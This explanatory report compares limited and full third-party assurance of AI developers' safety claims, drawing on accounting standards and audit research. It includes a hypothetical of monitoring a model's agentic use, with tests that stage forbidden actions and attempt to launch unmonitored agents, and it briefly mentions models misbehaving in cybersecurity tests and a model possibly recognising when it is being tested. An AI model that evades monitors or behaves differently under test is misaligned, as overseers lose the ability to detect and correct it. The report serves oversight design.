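# Limited and full third-party assurance of AI developers' safety claims

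## What limited and full assurance mean

In third-party assurance, an independent party examines a claim and states a conclusion about it so that other people can rely on the claim with more confidence. The best-known example is the audit of company accounts. Mökander's *Auditing of AI* (2023) dates the modern audit to 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to give investors audited statements, and describes related checks in workplace safety, food and aviation. The practice is new in AI. Developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish claims about how safe those models are and how well the developers follow their own safety rules. Evaluators, outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, test some of the models and review some of the claims.

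Limited assurance involves less checking than full assurance, and the reviewer concludes only that they found nothing to suggest a developer's safety claim is wrong. Full assurance, which accountants call reasonable assurance, takes enough testing for the reviewer to state that the claim is right, though never with certainty.

A claim OpenAI made in August 2026 illustrates the difference. The company announced that it had universal monitoring for risky actions across all agentic applications of Astra, a model it was preparing to release. In an agentic application, the model acts on its own, for example by running code, instead of only answering questions. The monitors read the reasoning Astra writes as it works and alert a security team, which can interrupt the model. OpenAI says the monitoring covers training and evaluation as well as ordinary use.

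A light check of this claim would rely mostly on information from OpenAI. The reviewer would ask staff which agentic applications exist and how the monitors connect to them, read the design documents, and compare OpenAI's list of applications with its list of monitors. They might also compare the number of agent sessions staff started in a month with the number the monitors logged, and ask for an explanation if the totals were far apart. OpenAI would then sign a statement that its list of applications was complete. If nothing looked wrong, the reviewer would report finding no reason to doubt the claim.

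A full check would put much of its effort into testing whether OpenAI's list is complete, because the claim is that monitoring is universal and a light check could easily miss an internal research tool that nobody had listed. The reviewer would build a separate list from records of computing use and access permissions, draw a random sample of sessions from it, and confirm that a monitor had scored each one. They would insert staged sessions with forbidden actions to see whether the alarm goes off and whether anyone steps in. They would also try to launch an unmonitored agent, and would repeat these tests on several dates. The conclusion would still cover only monitoring, and not the harder question of whether monitoring makes Astra safe enough to release.

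### The parts of an assurance job

Much of the vocabulary for this kind of assurance comes from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide. The standard covers assurance on subjects other than past financial results, such as sustainability reports or compliance with a law.

Every assurance job has at least three parties. The responsible party, which is OpenAI in the example, is accountable for what is being examined. The practitioner, or reviewer, examines it. The intended users are the customers, investors, governments and perhaps rival developers whom the reviewer expects to rely on the report. The responsible party often hires the reviewer, but the users or a legislature can do so instead. The users want a reviewer because the developer knows more than they do and has different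 interests. Economists call the losses caused by this difference in interests agency costs.

The reviewer measures the claim against criteria. For Astra, these would have to specify what counts as an agentic application, which actions count as risky and how quickly the security team must respond. IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and to be available to the users. Criteria that are unsuitable for full assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a developer with a vague promise cannot solve the problem by asking for the lower level.

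Evidence varies in quality as well as quantity. Evidence from outside the company is usually more reliable than evidence from inside it, and a reviewer usually learns more by watching a control operate than by asking someone whether it does. Written representations are among the weaker kinds of evidence. They are statements the company gives the reviewer as evidence, such as OpenAI's signed statement about its list, which the reviewer does not test independently. The IAASB requires some of them at both levels of assurance, including a confirmation that the company has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. It also expects the reviewer to consider whether they are consistent with the other evidence. A conclusion adds less to the developer's own word the more it depends on such statements.

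In an attestation engagement, a party other than the reviewer (usually the company) measures the subject against the criteria, and the reviewer checks the result. In a direct engagement, the reviewer does the measuring. Similarly, an AI developer can test its own model and ask an evaluator to review the results, or it can give the evaluator access to the model and let it run its own tests.

### How the accounting standards separate the two levels

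Much of ISAE 3000 applies equally to limited and full assurance. Where the requirements differ, the IAASB prints them in two columns, and its guidance gives examples of how the work differs in practice.

| | Limited assurance | Full (reasonable) assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identify areas where a serious error is likely | Identify the risks of serious error and assess them |
| Internal controls | Consider the process that produced the claim | Evaluate the design of the controls and confirm, by more than asking staff, that they are in place |
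| Gathering evidence | Rely more on questions to staff and on comparisons of figures; examine fewer items; accept coarser data | Examine more items; test whether controls work where the conclusion depends on them; seek more evidence from outside |
| If something looks wrong | Do further work until the doubt is resolved either way | Revise the risk assessment and change the planned tests |
| Conclusion | Negative form | Positive form |

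A reviewer who finds a sign of serious error during a limited check must pursue it and may not dismiss it as out of scope (fourth row). But a limited check is less likely than a full one to uncover such a sign.

IAASB's sample wording for full assurance is: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." An error is material if it is large enough to matter to the people who rely on the report. In the sample for limited assurance, the reviewer first cites the procedures and evidence, then writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the entity has failed to comply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for AI, in which an evaluator reports after three weeks of testing that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A hurried reader could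 mistake this for a finding that the system cannot do so.

Partly to prevent such misreadings, the reviewer must state in a limited-assurance report that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a full check would have given. The summary of the work is also usually longer than in a full-assurance report. The IAASB lets limited assurance range from just above the level that would make a more than trivial difference to users' confidence to just below full assurance. Two limited-assurance reports with identical conclusions can therefore represent very different amounts of work, and readers can tell how much was done only from the description of the procedures.

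American accountants make the same distinction under other names. In the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), an examination gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance. The examiner gives an opinion on whether the subject meets the criteria "in all material respects" (quoted in Linford & Co, *SSAE-21*). The reviewer reports whether they are "aware of any material modifications that should be made" (quoted in Deloitte, *AICPA Issues Revised Statement on Review Engagements*, 2020).

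The AICPA's standards board proposed revisions in 2026 that keep both levels. They would take effect in June 2029, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards*. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* explains that a review requires the same kind of evidence as an examination, but less of it. In a review, the accountant also does much less to establish that the information they use is reliable, and need not obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete.

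The board also reaffirms that questioning staff is never enough on its own, even for limited assurance. Normally the accountant also uses analytical procedures, comparing figures with one another and with what one would expect. These comparisons may be impracticable when the subject is not financial or numerical, in which case the accountant has to find another procedure. In company accounts, sales, debts and cash have to be consistent with one another, so a reviewer can notice a false figure just by comparing the numbers. AI safety claims offer fewer such cross-checks, so a limited review that copied accountants' usual methods would probably catch less than it does in accounting.

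### The audit risk model

Auditors decide how much work to do by splitting the danger of a wrong conclusion into parts. Inherent risk is the chance that a claim contains a serious error before anyone has applied any controls to it. For the Astra claim it might be high, because engineers keep building new internal tools and any statement about "all" of them goes out of date quickly. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct the error. Detection risk is the chance that the reviewer's procedures miss it as well. Accountants conventionally multiply the three:

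audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose inherent risk is 40% and control risk is 50%. The claim then has a 20% chance of being wrong when it reaches the reviewer. If detection risk is also 50%, there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong and the reviewer passes it. The reviewer can directly influence only detection risk, so they can set a target for audit risk and calculate the detection risk it requires. To hold audit risk to 1%, the reviewer needs a detection risk of 5% when the claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, but can accept 50% when that chance is only 2%. A light check may therefore be enough for a simple claim from a company with good internal controls.

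A person reading the finished report wants a slightly different number, namely the chance that the claim is wrong given that the report is clean, meaning that it finds no serious error. Let *p* be the chance of error beforehand and *d* the detection rate, the chance that the check finds a serious error if there is one (100% minus detection risk). Assume that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. Then:

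chance of error after a clean report = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The numerator is the share of all claims that are wrong but still receive a clean report, and the denominator is the share of all claims that receive a clean report.

Suppose 20 out of 100 claims are wrong. A light check that detects 50% of the wrong claims catches 10 of them and gives the other 90 claims a clean report. Ten of those 90 are wrong, so a claim with a clean report still has an 11% chance of being wrong. A full check that detects 95% catches 19 and leaves one wrong claim among 81 clean reports, or 1.2%. If only 2% of the claims are wrong to begin with, the light check lowers the chance of error to 1%, less than the full check achieved for the riskier claims, and a full check lowers it to 0.1%. The chance that a claim with a clean report is wrong therefore depends on how likely it was to be wrong before the check,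 as well as on the reviewer's effort, and the report usually doesn't estimate that initial likelihood.

False alarms would change these results only a little. If the light reviewer also wrongly rejected one sound claim in ten, the 11% would rise to 12%. The larger effect would be on the developers whose sound claims it rejected.

### When a full check is worth its extra cost

The same quantities give a rule for choosing between the two. The full check is worth its extra cost when

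(chance of error) × (gain in detection rate) × (loss avoided by detection) > extra cost

Brundage and colleagues, who propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, estimate that an audit at the lowest level would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more, though they stress that these figures are very uncertain. If a full check costs $500,000 more than a limited one, and the detection rates are still 95% and 50%, the extra money buys a gain of 45 percentage points. When the claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, the full check pays for itself if detecting the error would avoid a loss of about $5.6 million. When the chance is 2%, the loss has to be about $56 million. Developers' safety rules are meant to prevent much larger harms, such as large-scale cyberattacks, so by this arithmetic a full check of an important safety claim is easy to justify even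 when the claim is probably right.

The IAASB reaches a similar position without the arithmetic. It says the consequences of a wrong conclusion may be so great for users that anything less than reasonable assurance would mean little to them. But the third term of the rule is the loss avoided by detection, which can be much smaller than the harm itself. If the reviewer reports after the model is in wide use, or if the developer is free to ignore the finding, detection avoids little of the loss, so a more thorough check adds little.

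The rule is hard to use mainly because people rarely know the chance of error. IAASB treats the components of risk as matters of professional judgement, not precise measurement, and notes that reviewers cannot ordinarily put a number on the level of assurance. The 50% and 95% above are illustrations. Auditors of company accounts have long experience of what tends to go wrong, but reviewers of AI safety claims have little, and even developers change their minds about their own claims. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as "low rather than very low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1. It had become less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. A reviewer who had started from the earlier rating would have relied on an assessment that Anthropic no longer held.

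The chance of error also depends on whether employees expect a check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which employees tended to perform better when they anticipated an audit. The rule counts only the errors that a reviewer finds, so it undervalues a check that prevents them. It can also mislead a company into concluding, after several clean reports, that it no longer needs the reviewer, even though the prospect of review may have kept the reports clean. The effect on detection is less clear. Employees sometimes tell an outsider what they have not told their managers, but they may also keep quiet for fear of retaliation or of breaching a confidentiality agreement.

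Deliberate deception is the most serious problem for a light check. The IAASB counts both intentional and unintentional misstatements as errors, but intentional ones are harder to find. A question or a comparison of totals may well expose an honest mistake, because nobody has arranged the evidence to hide it. Someone who intends to deceive can prepare the answers, adjust the totals and sign the written representation. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect audits at the lower levels of their scale to detect some errors but to be less likely to detect fraud.

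Suppose that in the earlier example, 16 of the 20 wrong claims are honest mistakes and four are deliberate deceptions, and that the light check catches half of the mistakes and none of the deceptions. It now leaves 12 wrong claims among 92 clean reports, or 13%. Deceptions make up a third of the remaining wrong claims, up from a fifth before the check. So a light check can make claims more reliable on average without catching deceptive developers, whom users have most reason to worry about.

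Full assurance narrows this gap but does not close it, because reviewers still work from samples, use judgement and rely on evidence that is more often persuasive than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues hold that only audits at the top of their scale can rule out significant deception, and in January 2026 they considered such audits infeasible.

### Compliance, adequacy and methodology

The level of assurance describes only how thoroughly a reviewer checks. For AI developers, what the reviewer checks for usually depends on a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it will measure and limit severe risks from its models. Homewood and colleagues count 12 companies that had published one by May 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised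 the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

A compliance review checks whether the developer does what its framework says. An adequacy review checks whether the framework, or the developer's safety case built on it, is good enough to control the risk. Safety engineers have long combined the two questions. Mökander quotes a definition under which a safety audit compares what a business does with both what it says it does and what it should do. Separating the questions is useful because a developer can pass one review and fail the other. It may follow a weak framework exactly, or it may skip a step in its framework while taking sensible precautions that the framework doesn't mention.

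OpenAI's later statements about Astra show how questions of compliance and adequacy can overlap. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it believed Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for release. A compliance reviewer could confirm that OpenAI ran the required tests and that the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the framework, considered the results. But the framework makes release depend on whether the remaining risk is low enough, and minutes and test logs can't show whether it is. The reviewer has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate or report only that OpenAI followed its procedure.

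Homewood and colleagues see this as a general weakness of compliance reviews. When commitments are so vague that almost any conduct satisfies them, a review can become box-ticking. Their remedies mostly concern drafting. They would replace optional clauses with statements of the form "if this happens, we will do that" and ask reviewers to point out every commitment they could not test.

An adequacy reviewer needs the developer's reasoning as well as its rules. One form of that reasoning is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Another is the Risk Report that Anthropic published in February 2026, the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic uses the report to assess how far its systems pose catastrophic risks, given their capabilities and its precautions. A reviewer of such a document would ask whether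 the evidence supports the conclusion and whether Anthropic has left out any way things could go wrong. Anthropic removed the contents of an appendix before publication, so a reviewer limited to the published version would be judging an incomplete argument.

A methodology review is narrower, because the outsider critiques how the developer ran its own tests but does not repeat them. If OpenAI had tested Astra's monitors on staged attacks, a methodology reviewer would ask who wrote the attacks, how varied they were, whether Astra could tell that it was being tested, and how the graders scored attacks that the monitors detected too late. The reviewer can show that a test is too weak to support the developer's conclusion, but cannot verify that the developer ran the test as described or reported the results correctly, having no independent results to compare with the developer's. Someone would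 have to repeat at least a sample of the tests to verify either.

One report can combine these reviews at different levels of assurance. IAASB allows a reviewer to give a separate conclusion on each aspect of a subject, and to review only the aspects that have suitable criteria, as long as the report does not appear to cover the whole subject. A reviewer of Astra might give full assurance that the monitors covered every agentic application during a stated period, limited assurance that OpenAI followed the rest of its framework, and no conclusion on whether the remaining risk was low enough for release.

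## Why companies buy audits that no law requires

An audit of company accounts gives full assurance. It costs money and can turn up bad news, yet many companies have bought one when no law required it. The standard explanation comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976). *Theory of the Firm* examines what happens when the person running a firm owns only part of it. It opens with Adam Smith's 1776 warning that directors managing other people's money will not guard it as carefully as partners guard their own.

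In an agency relationship, a principal, such as a shareholder, engages an agent, such as a manager, to make some decisions on the principal's behalf. Jensen and Meckling divide agency costs into what the principal spends on monitoring the agent (monitoring costs), what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour (bonding costs), and the loss that remains because the agent still does not act entirely in the principal's interest (residual loss). An audit is a monitoring cost if the shareholders arrange it and a bonding cost if the manager does.

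### How the seller comes to want the check

Suppose a manager owns all of a firm worth $100,000. The manager could spend $10,000 of the firm's money on a grander office and contracts for friends. As sole owner, the manager would give up $10,000 for perks worth only $7,000 to them, so they leave the money in the firm.

Now the manager sells 40% of the shares. Diverting 10 from the firm costs the manager only 6, because the new shareholders bear the other 4, so the manager gains by taking perks worth 7. Buyers who foresee this value the firm at 90 and pay 36 for their shares, instead of the 40 they would have paid if they hadn't foreseen it. The manager then has 36 in cash, a remaining stake worth 54 and perks worth 7, or 97 in total. The diversion cost the firm 10 and gave the manager only 7, and the manager bears the whole loss of 3 because the buyers paid only what their shares were worth.

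The manager would therefore be better off if they could credibly promise to divert less. An audit that costs the firm 1 and cuts the diversion to 2 raises the manager's total to 98.4. The table also includes a lighter review, which costs 0.3 and cuts the diversion to 5.

| | No check | Lighter review | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money diverted | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Cost of the check | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Value of the firm | 90 | 94.7 | 97 |
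| Buyers pay for 40% | 36 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| Manager's 60% stake | 54 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| Value of the perks to the manager | 7 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Manager's total | 97 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

Jensen and Meckling prove the general result. Let α be the fraction of the firm the manager keeps, *V\** its value under a sole owner, and *V′* the value buyers expect once the manager has responded to owning less. Buyers pay (1 − α)*V′* and the manager's stake is worth α*V′*, so:

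manager's wealth after the sale = (1 − α)*V′* + α*V′* = *V′*

The manager's wealth falls by *V\** − *V′*, the firm's entire loss in value, whatever fraction the buyers hold. The perks make up for part of this loss.

It makes no difference who pays the auditor. If the buyers in the example had to pay the auditor's fee of 1 themselves, they would offer 38.2 for their shares (40% of 98, less 1). The manager would have 38.2 from the sale, a stake worth 58.8 and perks worth 1.4, again a total of 98.4.

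However, buyers will pay the higher price only if something prevents the manager from cancelling the audit. Once they have paid 38.8, a manager who cancelled it and diverted the full 10 would end up with 99.8. Jensen and Meckling list a contractual guarantee of an audit among their examples of bonding.

The theory also helps explain how thorough a check the seller will choose. Jensen and Meckling assume that each further dollar of monitoring prevents less diversion than the one before. In the table, the first 0.3 spent on monitoring prevents 5 units of diversion, and the next 0.7 prevents only 3 more. Every unit of diversion wastes 0.3, so moving from the review to the audit saves 0.9 and costs 0.7. If the audit cost 1.3 instead of 1, the manager would do better with the review. The choice between limited and full assurance depends on the same comparison of extra detection with extra cost,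 except that the manager counts only losses that lower the share price.

### Lenders and staff

Shareholders want more risk than lenders do. Lenders bear much of the loss if a gamble fails, but they never get back more than the agreed sum, so the shareholders keep the gain if it succeeds. Jensen and Meckling remark that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000.

Suppose a firm owes its lenders 80. It can choose a safe project that will bring in 100, or a gamble that will bring in either 150 or 30 with equal probability and is worth 90 on average. The safe project leaves the shareholders with 20. The gamble gives them 70 half of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 35. The lenders' average falls from 80 to 55. In general:

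shareholders' gain = lenders' loss − fall in the firm's value

The gamble lowers the firm's value by 10, but the shareholders prefer it because they gain 15 while the lenders lose 25. Lenders who expect this will lend only 55 in return for a promise of 80, so the owner who needs the loan bears the fall of 10, just as the seller of shares bore the waste.

Owners therefore have a reason to accept covenants, which are promises in the loan contract. These typically limit dividends, further borrowing and reductions in working capital. Many covenants use accounting figures, and a lender can enforce those only if the figures are right. The manager already collects much of the data, so it costs less for the manager to supply accounts and have an independent auditor vouch for them than for the lenders to produce their own. But Jensen and Meckling also point out that covenants protecting lenders completely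 would have to cover most of what the firm does, and the lenders would then almost be managing it. An audit of the covenant figures does not protect lenders against risks the contract leaves out.

Some lenders ask the auditor for more than the audited accounts. *Private lenders' demand for audit* (2017) examines clauses in loan contracts under which the auditor states to the lender that it knows of no default. These clauses are more common when the contract relies more on accounting figures, adjusts the borrower's income in more complicated ways, or involves more lenders or a longer loan. The auditor's statement is worded like limited assurance, but it may still increase the auditor's risk of being sued.

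The third conflict can arise without an outside investor. A chief executive depends on divisional heads but cannot fully control them, and they have their own aims. Jensen and Meckling mention in a footnote that this creates agency costs at every level of a firm, but they leave the analysis to others. Abdel-khalik (1993) used the idea to explain why private companies buy audits. An owner who expands from one shop to twelve can no longer count all the stock in person and has to trust the shop managers' figures. An audit makes up for some of that lost control.

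Abdel-khalik surveyed private American manufacturers and found that many bought audits. He used the audit fee to measure demand, and *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (Dedman, Kausar and Lennox, 2013) reports that he found higher fees at larger companies and at companies with debt covenants. The link with size is consistent with the idea of lost control but does not prove it, because larger companies also have more wealth at stake and often have more lenders and shareholders who want reliable accounts.

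### What companies do when they can choose

Businesses chose to be audited long before the law required it. In *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, Watts and Zimmerman (1983) found that British businesses submitted to some form of audit as early as the fourteenth century. They argued that Parliament's audit requirement of 1844 only wrote common practice into law. Audits became optional in 1856 and compulsory again in 1900, according to the chronology in *Audit Market Investigation*.

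The existence of early audits does not prove that investors demanded them. Maltby and Chandler, in *Auditing*, describe a rival view, in which companies volunteer for an audit when it suits them, for example to avoid stricter regulation of their reports or to get professional advice. Fear of company law can hardly explain fourteenth-century audits, but it might explain many in the nineteenth century. A better test is to compare companies that were all free to choose and see which bought an audit.

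Chow (1982) studied 165 American companies whose shares traded in 1926, before federal law required public companies to have audits. Dedman and colleagues report that 79% of those on the New York Stock Exchange had an audit, compared with 48% of those traded over the counter. The audited companies were larger and had more debt, and their loan contracts contained more covenants based on accounting figures. Chow also expected fewer audits where managers owned more of the shares, but did not test this.

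Later researchers looked for the same patterns in private companies and non-profit organisations. Carey and colleagues (2000) surveyed Australian private companies, and Hay and Davis (2004) studied incorporated societies in New Zealand. In Canada, Rennie and colleagues (2003) surveyed finance chiefs whose companies had just been allowed to drop the audit, and Senkow and colleagues (2001) analysed the same survey in more detail. The table shows these results, as Dedman and colleagues summarise them, alongside Chow's results and Dedman and colleagues' own. A dash means the summary gives no result.

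| Study | Organisations | Share with an audit | More common with more debt? | With more outside owners or managers? | With larger size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow | 165 US public companies | 79% and 48% | Yes | – | Yes |
| Carey and colleagues | 186 Australian private companies | 46% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hay and Davis | 380 New Zealand societies | 79% | Yes | – | Yes |
| Rennie, Senkow and colleagues | About 200 Canadian private companies | 73% | No | – | No |
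| Dedman and colleagues | 6,274 UK private companies | 71%, falling to 52% | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |

The British study is the largest of these. From January 2004 a private company in the UK could drop its audit if it met two of three conditions: sales of no more than £5.6 million, assets of no more than £2.8 million and no more than 50 employees. It still had to publish its accounts, so researchers could see what kind of company kept the audit. Dedman and colleagues followed companies that needed an audit in 2003 but not in 2004. These companies had average sales of about £2.1 million and fewer than four shareholders, and in 2003 they had paid about £5,100 on average for the audit.

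In the first year, 71% of the exempt companies kept their audits. The share fell to 60% in 2005 and 52% in 2006, though the number of companies in the data also fell, from 6,274 to 3,706. Dedman and colleagues suggest that some companies were slow to learn of the exemption or needed time to change their agreements with banks. Demand for audits just after a legal requirement ends may therefore be high partly because of habit and old contracts.

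The companies that kept the audit were mostly the kind that agency theory predicts would keep it. About 28% of them had a subsidiary, compared with 12% of those without an audit, which fits the conflict between top managers and the people below them. They had slightly more shareholders (4.0 on average, compared with 3.3). They were also more likely to issue new shares in the following year (15% compared with 11%), which is the finding closest to the example of the manager selling a stake. These links held after the researchers controlled for size, industry and other differences, although in the separate analyses for each year the link with new shares was clear only in 2005. The statistical model left much of the choice unexplained.

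The result for debt was weaker than the theory suggests. Companies with an audit had debts worth 21.7% of their assets, compared with 20.9% for companies without one. After adjustment, the difference was significant only in 2005. Dedman and colleagues point out that a bank that has long dealt with a small company can ask it for whatever information it wants. If a director pledges a house as security, the value of the house matters more to the bank than audited accounts.

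The Canadian results support the same conclusion. The amount of debt a company had did not predict whether it kept the audit, but a loan agreement requiring one did, and finance chiefs named lenders' requirements as their most important reason for keeping it. So debt creates demand for audits mainly when lenders depend on the published accounts, and less when they can investigate the company directly.

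### Signals, insurance and advice

Companies might also buy audits to show that their accounts are reliable. Managers know more than outsiders about how reliable the accounts are, and those with nothing to hide have less to fear from an auditor. If companies do buy audits for this reason, the decision to hire an auditor is some evidence that the accounts are reliable, even before outsiders read the auditor's report. Making audits compulsory removes this evidence, because dishonest companies then have to buy them too.

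Lennox and Pittman's *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* used the British exemption to separate what a company signals by choosing an audit from the assurance the audit provides. In *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an ISCA article for accountants in Singapore, Lennox reports that of 5,139 small private companies, 3,440 kept the audit in 2004 and 1,699 dropped it. The companies that kept it were audited in both 2003 and 2004, so outsiders had the same assurance as before. The only new information was that these companies had chosen the audit freely. Their credit ratings rose, even after the researchers allowed for changes in the economy and in the companies' size and performance.

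The ratings of the companies that dropped the audit fell. This second result is harder to interpret, because dropping the audit both removed the assurance and sent a bad signal. *The impact of voluntary audit on credit ratings*, by Dedman and Kausar, also found that British companies with voluntary audits had better ratings.

Signalling therefore adds to agency theory and is compatible with it. Choosing an audit would reveal little if auditors never caught anyone, because dishonest managers could buy one just as safely. In the data of Dedman and colleagues, companies that kept the audit had earned a return on assets of 7.3% in 2003, against 11.9% for those that dropped it, so the audit does not seem to signal high profits. Struggling companies may keep it because they have more need to show that they have not exaggerated their results.

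Companies that bought audits only because the law required them seem to have bought cheaper ones. In 2003, when every company in the sample still needed an audit, those that would later drop it paid £4,270 on average and the others paid £5,680. The gap remained after Lennox and Pittman allowed for company size and choice of audit firm. Lennox concludes that the first group had been keeping the cost of the audit as low as possible. A company that hires an auditor only because the law requires it may not want a thorough audit.

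Another explanation is that investors value the auditor as a kind of insurer. If they lose money because the accounts were false, they may be able to sue the auditor, who often still has money when the company has none. They might therefore value an audit even if it detected very little. Some of the British evidence fits this explanation. Of the companies that kept the audit, 6.7% had used one of the four largest audit firms in 2003, compared with 3.1% of those that dropped it. Companies with more of their assets in stock and unpaid customer bills, which expose the auditor to more liability, were also more likely to keep the audit. But a company might also choose a large firm because it wanted a better check, and suppliers may want those particular assets verified.

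Other facts count against insurance as the main reason, at least for small companies. Only about 5% of the British sample used one of the four largest audit firms, which have the most money to pay claims. Most outsiders also have a weak claim on the auditor under English law, because the House of Lords held in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990) that auditors generally owe no duty of care to investors who rely on a company's published accounts. And insurance cannot explain why credit ratings rose for companies that kept the audit, since the auditor had already offered the same protection in 2003 as it did in 2004. Insurance may matter more for large listed companies, whose auditors are richer and whose investors sue more often.

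Managers probably buy some audits partly because they want advice from their accountant. British companies that had bought other services from their auditor in 2003, such as tax work, were more likely to keep the audit. Dedman and colleagues attribute this to efficiency, because an accountant who already knows the business can audit it more cheaply and give better advice after the audit.

### Losses that nobody can charge for

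In their work on agency theory, Jensen and Meckling argue that an owner who brings in outside money bears the full cost of outsiders' distrust, and therefore has every reason to keep it low. This holds only if outsiders judge the danger correctly, at least on average. If the buyers in the share-sale example expected a diversion of 5 instead of 10, they would pay 38 without an audit. The manager would still divert 10 and end up with 99. An audit would leave the manager with only 98.4, so the manager would not buy one. Investors facing a new kind of risk, with no record of past losses, are more likely to misjudge the danger than four shareholders who know the manager.

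The people who bear the loss must also have a contract with the firm that lets them charge for the risk. Shareholders can offer less for their shares, and lenders can ask for more interest or refuse the loan. Others may rely on the audited accounts without paying for them, which is the usual argument for making audits compulsory. In ISCA's article, Lennox compares audits to street lighting and says companies will buy too few audits if nobody can charge everyone who benefits. He adds that the argument for compulsory audits is weak when few outsiders benefit, as with many small private companies.

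The problem is worse when the outsiders could be harmed. Suppose the firm worth 100 can save 2 by skipping a safety measure, but doing so exposes its neighbors to an expected loss of 10. The neighbors are not buying its shares or lending it money, so the firm does not have to offer anyone better terms to make up for the risk. An audit costing 1 that prevented the firm from skipping the measure would leave the owner worse off by 3. The owner therefore has no financial reason to buy the audit, even though it would prevent an expected loss of 10. The same can be true of an AI developer whose model endangers people who have never dealt with the company.

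## Company accounts: lighter review in place of an audit

Most private companies in the United States can decide how thoroughly an outside accountant checks their annual accounts. They can buy a compilation, which gives no assurance; a review, which gives limited assurance; or an audit, which gives full assurance. Tens of thousands of companies have made this choice and then borrowed from banks, so researchers can compare light and full checks of the same kind of claim.

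### Three services and their prices

In a compilation, the accountant puts the company's figures into the proper form and reads the result for obvious mistakes, but does not verify the figures. The accountant can own part of the company, as long as the report discloses the lack of independence.

A reviewer, who has to be independent, looks for figures that don't fit together and asks managers to explain them. If sales rose by 5% but unpaid customer bills rose by 60%, the reviewer would ask why, and would usually accept a plausible explanation. An auditor would also evaluate the company's internal controls and test individual records, for example by counting stock or asking customers to confirm what they owe.

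| | Compilation | Review | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant's work | Puts the figures into proper form | Compares figures and questions managers | Also evaluates controls and tests records |
| Must be independent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assurance | None | Limited | Full |
| Estimated fee | $6,400–$7,400 | About $15,000 | About $28,000 |
| Share of annual accounts | 32% | 45% | 22% |

The shares come from Badertscher, Kim and colleagues (2023), *Assurance level choice, CPA fees, and financial reporting benefits*, the largest comparison of the three services. The fees come from an earlier version of that study, *Verification Services and Financial Reporting Quality*. The researchers estimated what an average company in their main sample would pay, using fees for 424 jobs at one midsize accounting firm. Homewood and colleagues cite the 2023 study when explaining why they call their proposed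 outside checks on AI developers "reviews" and not "audits".

Larger companies buy more assurance. In the earlier version, which covers companies with at least $1 million in assets, 61% of the largest tenth had an audit, compared with 6% of the smallest tenth.

### How close a review comes to an audit

Private American companies do not publish corrections to their accounts, so Badertscher and colleagues could not count the errors that each service missed. They used four statistical signs of unreliable accounts instead. One comes from Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. About 30% of the numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9, but people who invent figures tend to spread the digits more evenly. The score is the average gap between the actual and predicted shares:

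score = (sum over the digits 1 to 9 of |actual share − predicted share|) / 9

A lower score suggests more reliable accounts. Another measure estimates the risk of serious misstatement from warning signs such as fast growth in stock and unpaid bills. The remaining two measure unusual accruals, which are income or costs that the company records before or after the cash changes hands. Accruals are easier to manipulate than cash because managers have to estimate many of them.

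Badertscher and colleagues conclude that a company that replaces accounts it prepared alone with reviewed ones gets 94% of the improvement in quality and 77% of the saving in interest that an audit would bring. Both figures appear in *Private Firms and the Economic Role of Accounting*, a survey of research on private companies by Bernard and Sutherland (2025).

The 94% includes the benefit of having an accountant put the accounts together, which a company also gets from a compilation, so it is not a detection rate. In the earlier version, compilations improved the Benford score by 0.0021, reviews by 0.0041 and audits by 0.0045, relative to accounts that companies prepared alone. A compilation therefore gave almost half of the audit's improvement without any checking. With compilations as the baseline, a review gave 83% of the audit's improvement.

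The improvements are also small. Accounts that companies prepared alone scored 0.056 on average, and even an audit improved that by only about 8%. Either accountants change little, or the score captures little of what they do. The researchers acknowledge that their measures may be too crude to detect the extra work in an audit. And since serious fraud is rare, reviews could match audits on the average score while missing most of the frauds that audits catch.

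Actual corrections to accounts would be better evidence. Clatworthy and Peel (2013) studied these for British companies and found that audited accounts were about half as likely as unaudited ones to need a later amendment for errors. But they did not separate reviewed accounts from other unaudited ones, so their result does not show how well reviews perform.

Audits did clearly better than reviews at companies with a lot of inventory. *Verification Services and Financial Reporting Quality* compares the quarter of companies with the most inventory, where it made up more than a third of assets, with all the others. Audits scored better on all four measures in the first group and on none in the second. The value of inventory depends on how much is in the warehouse, and a reviewer who only compares totals and questions managers may never find that out. A light check of OpenAI's claim to monitor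 every agentic application would have the same weakness.

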